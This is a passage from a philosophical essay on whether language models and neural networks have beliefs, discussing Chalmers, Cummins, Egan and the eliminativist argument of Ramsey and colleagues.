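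Chalmers's account nearly reverses Cummins's verdict on a strict reading. Chalmers would count the model's stored fact about the Eiffel Tower as a belief, provided the model has such attitudes at all, whereas Cummins would count it only as inexplicit information. For Cummins, the activation pattern that appears when someone asks about the fact is a better candidate for a belief, but Chalmers would call it a judgment.

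We can check how much of this conflict is about facts by describing the model without the word "belief". Chalmers and Cummins could agree that no part of the network reads the weights as a statement about the tower, and that later layers use the activations, and still disagree about which state should be called a belief. Chalmers thinks several notions are close to our ordinary notion of belief, and that disputes over which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal.

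One factual disagreement remains, over Cummins's claim that inexplicit information functions nothing like belief. The claim is true of CHESS's queen rule but not of everything in a network's weights. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false baking temperature used that temperature when designing software for an oven. But a fact that a model can recall in only one direction functions rather like the queen rule. Calling all of the information in the weights belief, or none of it, would hide this difference.

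Chalmers also tries to avoid the argument over the word "belief". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the models as having "quasi-beliefs". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that a quasi-belief meets exactly the definition of belief that philosophers like Dennett offer, but that Chalmers uses this definition only to define a new term. This lets people study the states without agreeing on whether they are real beliefs, though the new term is no more selective than Dennett's theory.

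### Agents that keep their beliefs in a file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of belief allow for artificial believers. Their main example is the language agent, a program that combines a language model with files of observations, goals and plans. A 2023 experiment placed such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there.

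They count these agents as believers on Dennett's theory and on theories based only on behavior and inference. They also count them as believers on Fodor's theory, which they take to require states that have meaning, have causal powers and largely conform to common-sense psychology. The sentences in the file meet all three conditions, so the agents have a language of thought, which is English. On Schwitzgebel's theory, the agents would be borderline cases if they have no conscious experiences. A theory that defines belief by the detailed workings of the human mind might exclude them altogether.

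This argument hardly conflicts with Cummins, because each agent's beliefs are sentences in its memory file, which the language model reads when it makes plans. These sentences are explicit representations and work as premises. But the file doesn't contain everything the agent needs to know. It may record that the agent wants to hold a party, while the information that parties need guests is presumably only in the model's weights. The argument gives no direct reason to call that information a belief.

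Researchers have also looked for beliefs inside the models. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) discuss four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for an internal state to count as a belief. Such states should generally be true, fit together, work the same way across different subjects and guide what the system does. Friedman and Duede find no consensus that language models have such states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the models have internal representations by the standards of several theories. But Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence unclear on whether those representations guide the output.

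Friedman and Duede add that a state could meet all four conditions and still be what philosophers call acceptance, treating something as true for practical purposes. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing his defence, without believing it. Acceptance changes with what is at stake, whereas belief should change only with the evidence. One could ask a model whether a mushroom is edible, first in a quiz and then on behalf of someone about to eat it. If its answer changed without new evidence about the mushroom, it probably did not believe the first one. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones could not distinguish belief from acceptance.

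### An argument that there are no beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues used neural networks to argue for a much more radical conclusion. Eliminativism about beliefs is the view that beliefs don't exist, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The argument is conditional, and its authors did not claim that its starting assumption about the mind was true. It runs as follows:

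1. Beliefs, as we ordinarily think of them, are separate states with meanings, and each can cause behavior or further beliefs independently of the others.
2. In certain networks, information about every proposition is spread over the same weights, so there are no such separate states.
3. If human minds are networks of this kind, people have no beliefs.

They supported the first premise with everyday examples. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau has long known that the hotel is closed and the train is out of service. When he concludes that the butler is lying, we assume there is a fact about which of these beliefs he used, or whether he used both.

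To support the second premise, they trained a small network to judge 16 statements about dogs, cats and fish. It had 16 input units, four units in the middle and one output unit, which gave a number above 0.9 for true statements and below 0.1 for false ones. It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which was not in its training data. They then trained another network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no part of the second network corresponded to the added statement. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers could find nothing else the networks shared because they stored it.

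They considered whether beliefs might be activation patterns, but rejected this because the patterns are too brief. A network has no pattern for kangaroos while it is processing something else. They also considered dispositions to produce such patterns. These last, but they all depend on the same weights, so it seemed impossible to say that one was active in a particular inference and another was not. Chalmers's proposal combines both suggestions, so it needs an answer to this objection.

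Ramsey and colleagues admitted that their argument would be in serious trouble if such networks turned out to store propositions separately in some hidden way. The example of the memory with two facts illustrated that information can be spread over shared weights and still be separable. Bushnaq and colleagues have since begun to find separable components in a real language model, though mostly for habits of writing.

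The networks of 1990 were also very simple. One common reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that such networks are too weak to explain even short-term memory, so they are poor models of a mind. Their single middle layer also left little room for one conclusion to lead to another. Larger networks do have intermediate steps. The Claude model that completed the sentence about Dallas, for example, had both a route through Texas and shortcuts that bypassed it. Researchers can investigate by experiment which route produced a given answer, and this is the same kind of question as which belief Clouseau used.

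### Egan's reply

Egan accepts that ordinary psychology treats beliefs as distinct causes, but denies that this tells us how the brain or a network must realise them. Ramsey and colleagues argued that a network has no separate part for each proposition, and inferred that no proposition's representation can play a causal role. Egan points out that this follows only if a cause must be a separate part at the lower level of description.

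Her example is the gene responsible for sickle cell anemia. Geneticists treat it as a distinct cause of the disease. The gene's chemical structure may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry, but nobody concludes that the gene doesn't cause anemia. Similarly, a belief could be a distinct cause in psychology even if the weights that realise it in a network looked like an arbitrary collection.

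She also appeals to evidence about how people understand belief. Children are good at attributing beliefs by the age of six, but they show no sign of having an opinion on whether a belief occupies its own part of the brain. Discovering that it doesn't would therefore hardly show them to be wrong. She suggests that a network's learning history and connection strengths may explain standing beliefs, and that its current activations may explain active ones. Chalmers drew a very similar division in 2025.

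Egan answers Martin Davies in the same way. Davies argued in 1991 that if someone infers that Oscar is unmarried from the fact that he is a bachelor, and makes the same inference about Elmer, one inner mechanism must produce both inferences. He concluded that if distributed networks have no such mechanism and our brains are like them, we are not believers. This is much the same requirement that Davies set for tacit knowledge. Egan replies that common sense requires a single ability, mastery of the concept "bachelor", but leaves open what mechanism provides it.

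Her reply does block the direct inference from shared weights to the absence of beliefs. But it doesn't explain what makes it true that Clouseau used one belief and not the other. Biologists can test a gene's effect by comparing people who have it with people who don't. A network needs a comparable test, such as changing the information about the hotel while keeping the information about the train. If no such change is possible even in principle, it is hard to see what it would mean to call the two beliefs distinct causes.

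Cummins's idea can support either side, depending on how strictly his conditions are read. If weights carry only inexplicit information and such information is never belief, then a network has no standing beliefs. If the brain stores what it knows in the same way, people have none either, although they might still have active judgments. An eliminativist could welcome this conclusion, but it requires the strict reading, and the case of the sleeping zoologist is already a problem for that reading. On the milder reading, inexplicit information can be the lasting basis of a belief as long as the system can recall it, reason from it and revise it.

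CHESS's queen rule also suggests that Ramsey and colleagues were looking for the wrong thing. The rule is a separate line of the program with a clear meaning, it directly causes early queen moves, and a programmer could delete it without altering the rest of the program. In those respects, it fits their description of beliefs better than any fact in their networks did. But it has no role in producing or changing other beliefs. A fact spread over millions of weights could have such a role, even if nobody could point to where the network stored it.
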